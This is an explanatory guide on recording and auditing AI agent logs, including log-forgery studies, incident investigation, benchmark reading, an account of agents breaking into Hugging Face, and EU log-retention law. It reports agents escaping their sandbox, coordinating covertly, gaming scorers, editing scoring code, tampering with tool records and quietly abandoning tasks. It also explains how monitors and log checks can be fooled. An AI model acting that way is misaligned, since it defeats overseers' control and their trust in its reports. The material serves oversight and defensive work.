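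Next, they gave aider, a programming agent, a hash chain and made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, with the claim that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs, as designed, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

The study also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a research agent for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one at once, the harness rejects them and asks for a single call, but it doesn't log the model's reply or the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 logs were missing tool calls. Of the 412 calls in those runs, 37 were missing. Of these, 21 were sent in groups, 14 contained a setting that the harness rejects, and two had no clear explanation.

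The harness had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so the logs left out few completed actions. But they didn't show everything the model had attempted. If the shop's harness worked this way, a blocked attempt to refund $500 would leave no entry.

Such gaps were uncommon. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with an independent record, a second account of the same run that neither the harness nor the agent controls. They found 33 logs (9%) that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. Misleading logs are hard to spot because they look as orderly as any others.

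### What readers notice

Even a careful reader may miss a false log. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy, either removing a piece of text, rewriting one, or adding a made-up one. They refined the changes until a model from Anthropic, given both versions side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. A second model managed 60.9%, slightly better than chance.

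Three models then read the logs one at a time, as did 20 volunteers. Three volunteers judged each log, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

False alarms matter as much as detections. Suppose somebody has altered ten of a company's 100 logs. At these rates, Gemini would flag eight or nine of the altered logs and about 38 of the 90 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be right. About half of Claude's flags would be right, but it would miss half of the altered logs.

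Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude called seven of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also five of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called eight of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both flagged logs with the invented paragraph more often (Claude all 14, DeepSeek 11), probably because the paragraph mentioned a test run that appeared nowhere else in the log.

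The models also overstated how many of their quotations were corroborated. Dai and colleagues counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output. Claude described 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

The logs still helped the models find faults. With the log, the three models correctly named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less with only the finished code. A developer who trusts the harness can learn a lot from its log, but an outsider in a dispute who lacks that trust can't make up for it by reading the log more carefully.

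### Comparing the log with an independent record

Dai and colleagues then tested whether an independent record could expose false logs. Their method has four steps:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model stores every request and every reply.
2. The system around the harness records each program that starts and each file that changes.
3. Both streams go into a ledger that the harness can't change. Each row has a chained fingerprint, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
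4. After the run, a program splits the log into pieces, such as one model reply or one tool output, and compares them with the ledger in both directions. A piece found only in the ledger is an omission. A piece found only in the log is an invention or a rewritten entry.

The comparison has to work in both directions, because checking only that every log entry appears in the ledger would miss every omission.

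For the strictest test, the team fixed all the rules in advance and then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5, for 84 runs. They made altered copies of 66 of the logs. The program caught 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and 29 of 30 omissions. It reported no invented or rewritten text in the 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing text in 15 of them, all of which SWE-agent had really omitted. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the team also compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledgers of different runs, and the program flagged every one.

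The later test is better evidence about false alarms because the team set its rules in advance. In an earlier test, the comparison exposed 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, mostly because harnesses save a final tool output that they never send to the model. After the team added exceptions for such cases, the comparison flagged only one clean log, but the team had already read the logs when they wrote some of those exceptions.

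The original comparison missed false passages that repeated genuine ones, because it checked only whether a passage appeared in the ledger. The team gave a model the rules and asked it to add a false passage to each of 100 logs without detection. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but the original comparison accepted all 35 that repeated a genuine passage. After the first 50 attempts, the team wrote a one-line repair, and the repaired comparison caught all of the next 50. In the refund case, someone could also copy the entry for a genuine refund to make one payment look like two. Each event in the independent record should therefore match only one log entry.

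A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log, and then the proxy's copy will be false too. Dai and colleagues built a harness that, in 11 runs, reported failed tests as passing, both to the model and in the log. The record of programs exposed all 11 because it contained each test program's exit code. This is a good reason to record what programs do as well as what the harness and the model send each other.

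The proxy added only about a thousandth of a second to each call. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, although the team's own version took 2.78 times as much because it kept many duplicates.

These results come from a benchmark that the team built and altered. It covers five harnesses and 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, all run by a single organisation. A careful fraudster might make changes that the team's script never tried, and long runs with many agents would be harder to compare. The comparison also missed a change from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output, because that output never went back to the model.

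The ledger must also be trustworthy, because whoever operates it could rewrite it to match a false log, and the comparison wouldn't detect this. The team partly addressed this by retrieving OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But when they later tested two more harnesses, OpenAI returned copies for only about three-quarters of the calls. The copies also cover only the conversation with the model, so they can't confirm what a program did afterwards.

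### Choosing the independent record

The right independent record depends on the claim being checked. Zhao gives the example of an invented law firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. In its log, one email to a press address has a confirmation from the chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The log entry is true, since somebody did click to confirm, but the email broke the firm's policy, which requires an approval on the permission server.

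Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim. One proven exception contradicts it, even if other records are missing. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, as it would be if the agent sent an email during an hour for which the permission server's log had been lost.

The payment service's ledger is the best independent record of the shop's refunds. Order lookups and emails don't pass through that service, so to record them the shop needs a network proxy or another recorder that the harness doesn't control.

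### An acceptance test

Before the shop relies on its log, it should compare the log with an independent record of a trial. Following Zhao, it should first write down the exact claim it is testing, such as "Every call that agent version 2.4 made to an outside service during the trial has a log entry with the same call identifier and arguments." It should also name the two records, say who writes each, and set the rule for passing.

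The trial should include the situations in which logs tend to fail. The shop should interrupt some calls, restart the harness halfway through a run, trigger automatic retries and have the model send several calls at once. It should also remove a few entries from a copy of the log to confirm that the comparison detects that they are missing.

Suppose the independent record contains 200 events, the log contains 196, and 195 match one to one. Then:

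- omitted from the log: 200 − 195 = 5
- in the log without a counterpart: 196 − 195 = 1
- share of independently recorded events that the log covers: 195 ÷ 200 = 97.5%

Comparing only the totals would suggest four missing events. Worse, a log with five omissions and five invented entries would have 200 entries, so the comparison would reveal no errors.

The shop should investigate all six mismatches, starting with any that involve money.

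| Mismatch | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Five omitted events | The harness crashed or its queue lost entries | Whether the events cluster around a restart or a storage failure |
| | The harness doesn't log certain calls | Whether all five were retries, refused calls or calls sent together |
| | Another program acted outside the harness | Which program made the connection |
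| | Somebody deleted the entries | Whether the witness counted more than 196 entries |
| One entry without a counterpart | The harness blocked the call before it left | Whether the entry records a refusal |
| | The call took a route that the independent record doesn't cover | The records of the service that received it |
| | Somebody or something invented the entry | The model's stored reply and the service's records |
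| | The entry is an altered version of an omitted event | Whether one of the five has the same time or identifier but different details |

The last explanation would change the count. If the log has a refund of $60 at 14:02:11 and the independent record has one of $80 at the same time, they are probably the same event, so the log would have four omissions and one wrong entry.

If a call took a route that bypassed the proxy, at least 201 events would have taken place and the proxy's independent record would be missing one. The shop would then have to find that route and either close it or record the calls that use it, because other actions could take it without appearing in either record.

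Coverage of 97.5% contradicts the claim that every call has an entry. How serious the gap is depends on which calls are missing. Five missing lookups are a nuisance, but five missing refunds could be worth hundreds of dollars. The shop could reasonably tolerate a known, documented gap in lookups, but it shouldn't accept any unexplained omission of an action that changes something outside the agent. After fixing the causes, it should run the trial again.

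Even a perfect second trial would leave some doubt. If a harness loses 1% of events at random, the chance that it loses none of 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real omissions tend to cluster around particular faults, so a trial that never triggers the fault could miss it. The shop should therefore keep comparing the two records after the agent starts working for customers, and repeat the full trial whenever it changes the harness or the model. SWE-agent's logs were missing far more calls with some models than with others, because some models sent several calls at once more often.

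## Finding out what went wrong from the log

An investigation usually starts with a bad outcome, such as a customer receiving $160 instead of $80. Even a log that matches an independent record may fit several explanations, and the strangest entry isn't always the one with the mistake. Investigators therefore need to work in a fixed order, or they may settle on the first plausible explanation and read every later entry as support for it.

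### From the harm to its cause

The procedure has six steps:

1. State the harm and fix a time window around it.
2. Copy the records of every system involved, and join them.
3. Rebuild the order of events.
4. Find the first wrong step.
5. List the rival causes and check what each one predicts.
6. State what is missing.

The window for the refund should start before the customer's message at 14:02:05, at the last change to the model, the harness or the shop's instructions, because that change may be the cause. It should end at the payment service's notice at 14:09:30. If the agent read a note from an earlier run, the window should include that run too. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, an attacker can also build up a compromise gradually, in which case the first relevant entry may be months old.

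The shop can use request identifiers to match entries in the payment service's ledger to entries in its own log. It should mark matches based only on time and amount as less reliable.

Clocks on different machines disagree, but each request and reply limits how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the harness sends a call at time *s* and receives the reply at time *r*, both on its own clock, and the payment service's clock records the refund at time *t*. If the service made that record between the sending and the reply, the correction *c* that converts the service's time to the harness's time must satisfy

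*s* − *t* ≤ *c* ≤ *r* − *t*.

The harness sent call B at 14:02:49 and received the reply at 14:02:50. If the service recorded refund 902 at 14:02:46, its clock was three to four seconds slow. Refund 901, which the service recorded at 14:02:09, therefore went through at 14:02:12 or 14:02:13 on the harness's clock, almost half a minute before the harness stopped waiting at 14:02:41. The service had handled the request without delay, and only the reply was lost. If the agent had looked up the order before retrying, it would probably have found the refund.

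The first wrong step is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the harm. Here it is entry 4, where the agent retried with a new key instead of k-41. The timeout in entry 3 is the first unusual entry, but the agent did nothing wrong there. The shop could also have prevented the loss weeks earlier by making the harness reuse keys, so its report should include the missing safeguard too.

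In longer runs, it helps to work backwards from the harm, asking at each step where the wrong value came from. Shah and Kathrotia describe how a mistake in a summary can be stored as a fact when the harness later extracts memories from it. They also cite tests with planted failures, in which faults spread further when more agents worked in sequence, and blind retries repeated the original error.

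Rival causes often leave different counts in different records. For the double refund, the shop could compare four:

| Possible cause | Calls the model requested | Requests at the network proxy | Refunds in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeated the call | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The harness resent the call with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The payment service processed one request twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
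| An employee also issued a refund by hand | 1 | 1 | 2, one without the agent's identifier |

The ledger contains two refunds whatever the cause, so identifying the cause requires comparing the counts in all three records. Here all three counts are 2, which leaves only the model as the possible cause. Finding out why the model repeated the call requires replaying the run with one change at a time.

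The shop's report should end by listing what remains unknown. For example, nobody recorded what a lookup at 14:02:49 would have returned, so the claim that checking would have helped is an inference. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single truth about an incident, because the people involved experienced it differently. A customer who asked for "both charges" to be dealt with may not think anything went wrong.

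### What a final score hides

The refund was discovered because the money didn't add up. But many faulty runs draw no complaints because their results look right. This is a particular problem for benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an automatic scorer) because companies use the scores to decide which agents to trust. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which the logs showed that a score was misleading.

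Some scores were too high because agents got credit without doing the task as intended. Agents that were supposed to answer questions by searching the web found the benchmark's own data on a public site, noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. Programming agents found the correct fix in a later version of the code they were meant to repair. One agent that was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the scripts read text files instead. Others changed the scoring code so that it reported success whatever they did.

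Other scores were too low. Installing software packages that were missing from one security test raised performance by 10%. A scoring error on another benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict limits on numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a third by 17%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes refused a security task or quietly stopped working on it. The scorer counted both as failures, so anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

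A correct score can still be a poor guide to what an agent will do at work. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming benchmark. Scores also don't separate dangerous failures from minor ones. An agent that makes a small typing error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide what they want to learn before they read any logs, because different aims need different standards of proof. Someone looking for cases where an agent deleted a database should accept many false alarms, since each is easy to check and missing a real case is serious. Someone measuring how common a behaviour is has to limit both false alarms and missed cases. The evaluator then writes a rule for labelling the behaviour and has people check the labels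 on logs that weren't used to write the rule.

The next step is to compare the labels with the outcomes. If agents cheat only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating doesn't inflate the score. To measure how a behaviour relates to success, the evaluator can compute a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(success with the behaviour) ÷ P(success without it).

Suppose the shop's agent looked up the order before retrying in 100 runs and retried without looking it up in another 100. If 90 runs in the first group and 60 in the second ended correctly, the ratio of the success rates is 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. This doesn't prove that looking up the order helps, because the agent may do it more often in easy cases. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment.

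Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's method matters even when it succeeds, because people use benchmarks to predict how it will behave elsewhere. If an agent copied the answers from the internet, its success doesn't show that it can do a task whose answers aren't online. They also argue that better benchmarks wouldn't make log reading unnecessary, since nobody can anticipate every shortcut an agent will find.

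### How much of the reading software can do

Reading every log by hand is impractical when a test produces thousands of long ones, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the first wrong step. The early results were poor. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems. On TRAIL, where people had marked the errors in agents' traces, models that could take in very long texts also did badly at locating them. Later models and methods may do much better.

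Results from 2026 are more encouraging, though they come from easier tests. In Dai and colleagues' study, models given the log usually named the fault correctly, but naming a fault in a short programming task is easier than finding the step where it began among several agents. Shah and Kathrotia used transfer records to trace the faults they had planted to their root causes, but real failures may have several causes, or one that no field in the log describes. Neither study repeated the Who&When test, so their results can't be used to measure improvement on the 14.2%.

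Models also do well at narrower questions, but they raise false alarms. In the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues asked two models which of the 50 tasks were themselves faulty, and compared the answers with their own check, which found 25 faulty tasks. They also compared the findings of a team at Amazon, which had checked the tasks separately, with their own.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Flags confirmed | Faulty tasks missed |
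|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

The models missed very little, but about a third of their flags were wrong. They are therefore good at narrowing down what people need to review, but too unreliable to make the final judgment. The reference isn't perfect either, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

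Sometimes the log lacks the information needed to find out what went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a program for checking rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. It could not have enforced a rule such as "no second refund while the first is unresolved". The study also tested a simple check on where information came from. A single planted line of text fooled this check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Anyone who uses a model to read logs should remember that the agent, or an attacker, wrote some of the text.

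### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in tested most of this procedure. Agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research each reconstructed the events from different records.

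When Hugging Face began investigating the intrusion, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these logs to commands, test submissions and its own platform logs to build a timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline at length. It covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between July 9 and July 13. The true number may be higher, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total is a poor measure of the damage.

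Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to read the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also avoided sending stolen passwords to other companies. The log was confusing because it mixed events with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled malicious software, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

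Accounts of how Hugging Face noticed the intrusion differ but are compatible. The company credits its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, with connecting the signals that exposed the break-in. SANS describes early probes that each fell below the level at which staff would have acted. A newsletter, Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, reports that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the team on call. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the failure to alert would explain why the company has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

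OpenAI also had warnings. According to its incident report, staff traced an alert on June 27 to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a server meant for software packages as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, another alert led to evidence that agents had taken control of that server. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and security tests resumed on July 7.

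A third alert, on July 19, also showed no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the link the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that it had also come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they could connect it only because both had kept these details.

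The three inquiries covered different periods, which affected the first wrong step each could find. Hugging Face's timeline begins on July 9. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 4,914 of the actions to July 9 and 10, before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. An inquiry starting at that point would have missed more than a quarter of the record. METR and Redwood mostly examined events from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's table of events goes back to April 20. OpenAI also examined training and found that models had been rewarded for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. Depending on the period examined, the first wrong step could be an agent's escape, the decision in June to let the test continue, or a reward given months before.

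### Two accounts of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents came to steal the test's solutions. This fits its evidence, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the benchmark or a related one. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions.

METR and Redwood read the agents' reasoning traces and messages inside OpenAI and reached a different view. Greenblatt reports that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer graded answers, so they could trick it.

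The stolen datasets don't show which motive the agents had, because an agent with either motive would have wanted them. Figures in OpenAI's own report favour METR and Redwood's explanation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Looking for a solution is of little use if the task has none. The traces and messages are also the only direct evidence of motive, although traces can omit what influenced an agent. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so some probably did want solutions.

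METR and Redwood worked under tight limits, which Greenblatt sets out:

- Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits.
- OpenAI supplied the records, which comprised about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. A small part of the relevant activity was missing.
- OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The researchers state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
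- The researchers had to reconstruct the times of events, which may contain small errors.
- There was too much text for three people, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The researchers did correct mistakes when they had more records. At first, they thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

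About 7% of the transcripts Greenblatt's team evaluated were false in places, but OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to tamper with tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may concern different copies of the record, and checking this would require an independent record. Greenblatt's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not tasked with verifying it.

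### Reading logs while agents run

Reviewing logs live can help developers stop harm instead of only explaining it afterwards. Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its use of models to monitor agents' reasoning traces and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. It aims to monitor all tool use by its models and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign.

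OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their attempts at deception. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor nearly always looks better on the case that prompted it than on new ones. OpenAI also doesn't give a false-alarm rate with the claim.

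The July test launched tens of thousands of agents, so a monitor that wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless runs could raise hundreds of false alarms. A team dismissing that many could overlook a real one. A monitor that reads each run separately could also miss a plan spread over many agents.

A shop can start with fixed rules, which are simpler. Most of its costly errors follow patterns that a rule can catch, such as a second refund while the outcome of the first is unknown. These rules need no model and will rarely be wrong. The shop can then use a model to check only the runs that involve large sums or unusual requests.

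Staff also have to act on alerts. OpenAI's staff investigated the June 27 alert and correctly identified the test and the message board, but they let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody responds to an alert.

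## Deciding how long to keep logs and how to protect private data

OpenAI's reconstruction of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face covered events as far back as April 20. If the company had deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have lost the first month of those events. Keeping logs longer helps investigators, but it also means a thief could steal more private conversations. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping logs, while others require organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

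### The minimum in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has four articles on logs. They apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
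| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the first duty and gives three purposes for the logs. They must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or purpose. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and help deployers monitor it in use.

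Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The Act has no equivalent list for agents and doesn't mention tool calls, permissions or reasoning traces. The appliedAI Institute advises providers to decide what to record based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Technical standards should eventually specify the details.

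*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI systems share consequential work, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough to comply with Article 12. It says logs should also cover the exchanges between people and AI systems, because many failures in shared work come from confusion over who is responsible or from weak oversight. This is a reasonable reading of Article 12's three purposes, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

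Article 12 requires the system to be able to record throughout its lifetime, but doesn't require anyone to keep each entry for that long. The other two articles set the retention period. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can change this, especially data protection law. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

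Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a supplier runs the agent and stores its logs, the deployer may have few logs to keep. The deployer still has to monitor the system and report serious incidents, which is hard without a record, so it should agree in its contract with the supplier who stores which logs and how quickly it can get a copy. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that deployers often lack.

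### Which agents are high-risk

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, in two cases. The first is when the AI is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is when the system's use is listed in Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the listed uses include recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance pricing, education and law enforcement.

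The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, since ordinary retail refunds aren't among these uses. An agent that sorts the shop's job applications would be high-risk. If the shop used its refund agent to sort applications, the shop could also take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system marketed for a broad range of tasks as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so splitting recruitment among several agents probably wouldn't exempt a company.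 The guidelines aren't final and won't bind courts.

A system that doesn't materially influence a decision can be exempt. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* says this exemption is difficult to claim for an agent that uses tools and then acts without a person's involvement. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, as the law firm Cooley points out.

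### The new dates

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that July through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product law, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Earlier guides, including Help Net Security's from April 2026, still give the old date. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension if technical standards are late.

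A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Developers often replace an agent's model or harness, and each replacement might count as a significant design change. A deployer that expects regular updates would be unwise to rely on this exception.

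The Omnibus also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technologies that organisations use when they apply to assess high-risk systems. This adds no logging duties for agents.

### Rules outside the EU

Elsewhere, the duties most likely to affect agents come from laws that weren't written for them. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This would include data from an agent that screens job applicants. US health privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data.

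A company that uses one agent in several places therefore can't use a six-month period everywhere. It has to find the longest minimum period that applies to each kind of record and check whether local privacy law allows it to keep the rest for that long.

### Reasons to keep less

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect and to keep it only as long as they need it for their purpose. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, although it may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or for a legal claim. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The refund agent has no such baseline, so the shop has to justify its own retention period, perhaps by citing accounting rules or the time customers have to dispute a payment.

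The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators were still negotiating them after the AI Act changes took effect, so companies should base their plans on the existing rules.

Agent logs are especially intrusive because they can include data about people who never used the agent. If an agent searches a customer's mailbox for a receipt, the log may include messages from the customer's doctor or employer. The reasoning trace may also contain guesses about the customer, such as that they seem short of money.

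Logs can also expose a company's secrets. The shop's instructions might contain supplier prices, or the rule that refunds of up to $100 need no approval, which a fraudster could exploit. Passwords and access keys are a more immediate danger. If an agent runs a command with an access key in its arguments, a harness that records every argument will save the key. AWS warns that personal data and credentials can also end up in reasoning traces, so removing them only from tool calls isn't enough.

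A log also combines data that was previously spread across mailboxes, order systems and payment records. Anyone who steals the log gets all of that data at once, perhaps along with working keys to the systems it came from.

But investigators often need the material that privacy rules discourage keeping. Ezell and colleagues give chains of thought and browser histories as examples of sensitive information that public incident reports leave out. If a log records only "read one email", investigators can't use it to find an instruction hidden in that email. The shop should therefore keep the full content for a limited time and let only a few people read it.

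### What model suppliers keep

The company that runs the model may have a copy of every conversation, but usually not for long. To check for abuse in 2025, OpenAI by default kept text from businesses using its API for up to 30 days, and Google kept such text for its Gemini models for 55 days. Suppliers change these periods, which can also vary between features of the same service, so a deployer should check the terms for each feature it uses.

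Some customers negotiate zero retention, which means the supplier doesn't store their prompts and replies after processing them, except where the contract allows it. This is useful for a hospital or a bank because much less of its data can be stolen from the supplier. However, the customer also loses a copy of the prompts and replies that it may have been relying on.

Suppose the shop has a zero-retention contract and its harness uses OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out message text. A week later, a customer complains about the double refund. The supplier has no copy of the conversation, the harness has only timings and identifiers, and the payment service has a record of two refunds. Each organisation has followed its settings, but nobody can tell what the model received before it sent the second request.

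Ordinary contracts can produce the same result more slowly. If the retention period is 30 days, a complaint on day 40 comes too late. Even within that period, the supplier may not return everything, as Dai and colleagues found when they asked OpenAI for its stored copies.

A customer could keep Codex's encrypted reasoning for years without being able to read it, because only OpenAI can decrypt it. Before an agent starts work, its deployer should try to rebuild a run from the previous week using records the deployer holds.

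### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A supplier may also have to keep data that it promised to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence.

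The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers of the API. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

In October 2025, the court ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already preserved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

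For nearly five months, chats that users deleted disappeared from their view but stayed in OpenAI's storage. A deployer that tells customters "we delete your conversations after 30 days" should add that a court may require it to keep them longer. An order to preserve logs also can't recover text that nobody stored, which is an advantage of collecting less.

The shop could face the same duty without an order. Under US law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant records, and a court can penalise it for losing them. If the customer's lawyer writes about the refund, the shop must suspend its normal deletion for that run. Shortening the retention period after the letter arrives would look like destroying evidence.

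### Five ways to limit the risk

The shop can combine several techniques, since each protects against a different danger and removes something an investigator might want.

| Technique | What it protects against | What it can cost an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | Private data or passwords ever reaching the log | A wrongly removed value is gone for good |
| Separate storage for content | Routine readers seeing whole conversations | Readers need a second permission, and links can break |
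| Encryption, with later destruction of the key | Old copies and backups remaining readable | Nobody can read the content after the key is gone |
| Tiered retention | Keeping everything as long as the most important records | Detail disappears before the basic entries |
| Extension after an incident | Routine deletion destroying evidence | It works only if somebody notices in time |

AWS recommends redacting personal data before it reaches storage, because otherwise every later use of the log would raise a data protection problem. This rule is right for passwords and access keys, which no investigator needs to read, but it goes too far for other personal data. A filter could mistake the order number 5521 for the last digits of a payment card, or remove the address where an agent wrongly sent a parcel. It could also miss a password that the customer described in a sentence.

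A good compromise is to replace each private value with a label, such as "phone number 1", and label that value the same way throughout the run. An investigator can then tell whether the agent used the same number in two calls without learning the number.

Separate storage keeps the short entries in one place and the prompts, replies and traces in another. An employee checking how many refunds failed today needs only the short entries. Anyone opening the other store should have to give a reason, and that store should log who opened what.

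Encryption makes deletion more reliable. It works in four steps:

1. The harness creates a random key for each run.
2. It encrypts the run's content before storing it.
3. It puts the key in a separate key store, which has its own short-lived backups.
4. When the retention period ends, the key store destroys the key and its backups.

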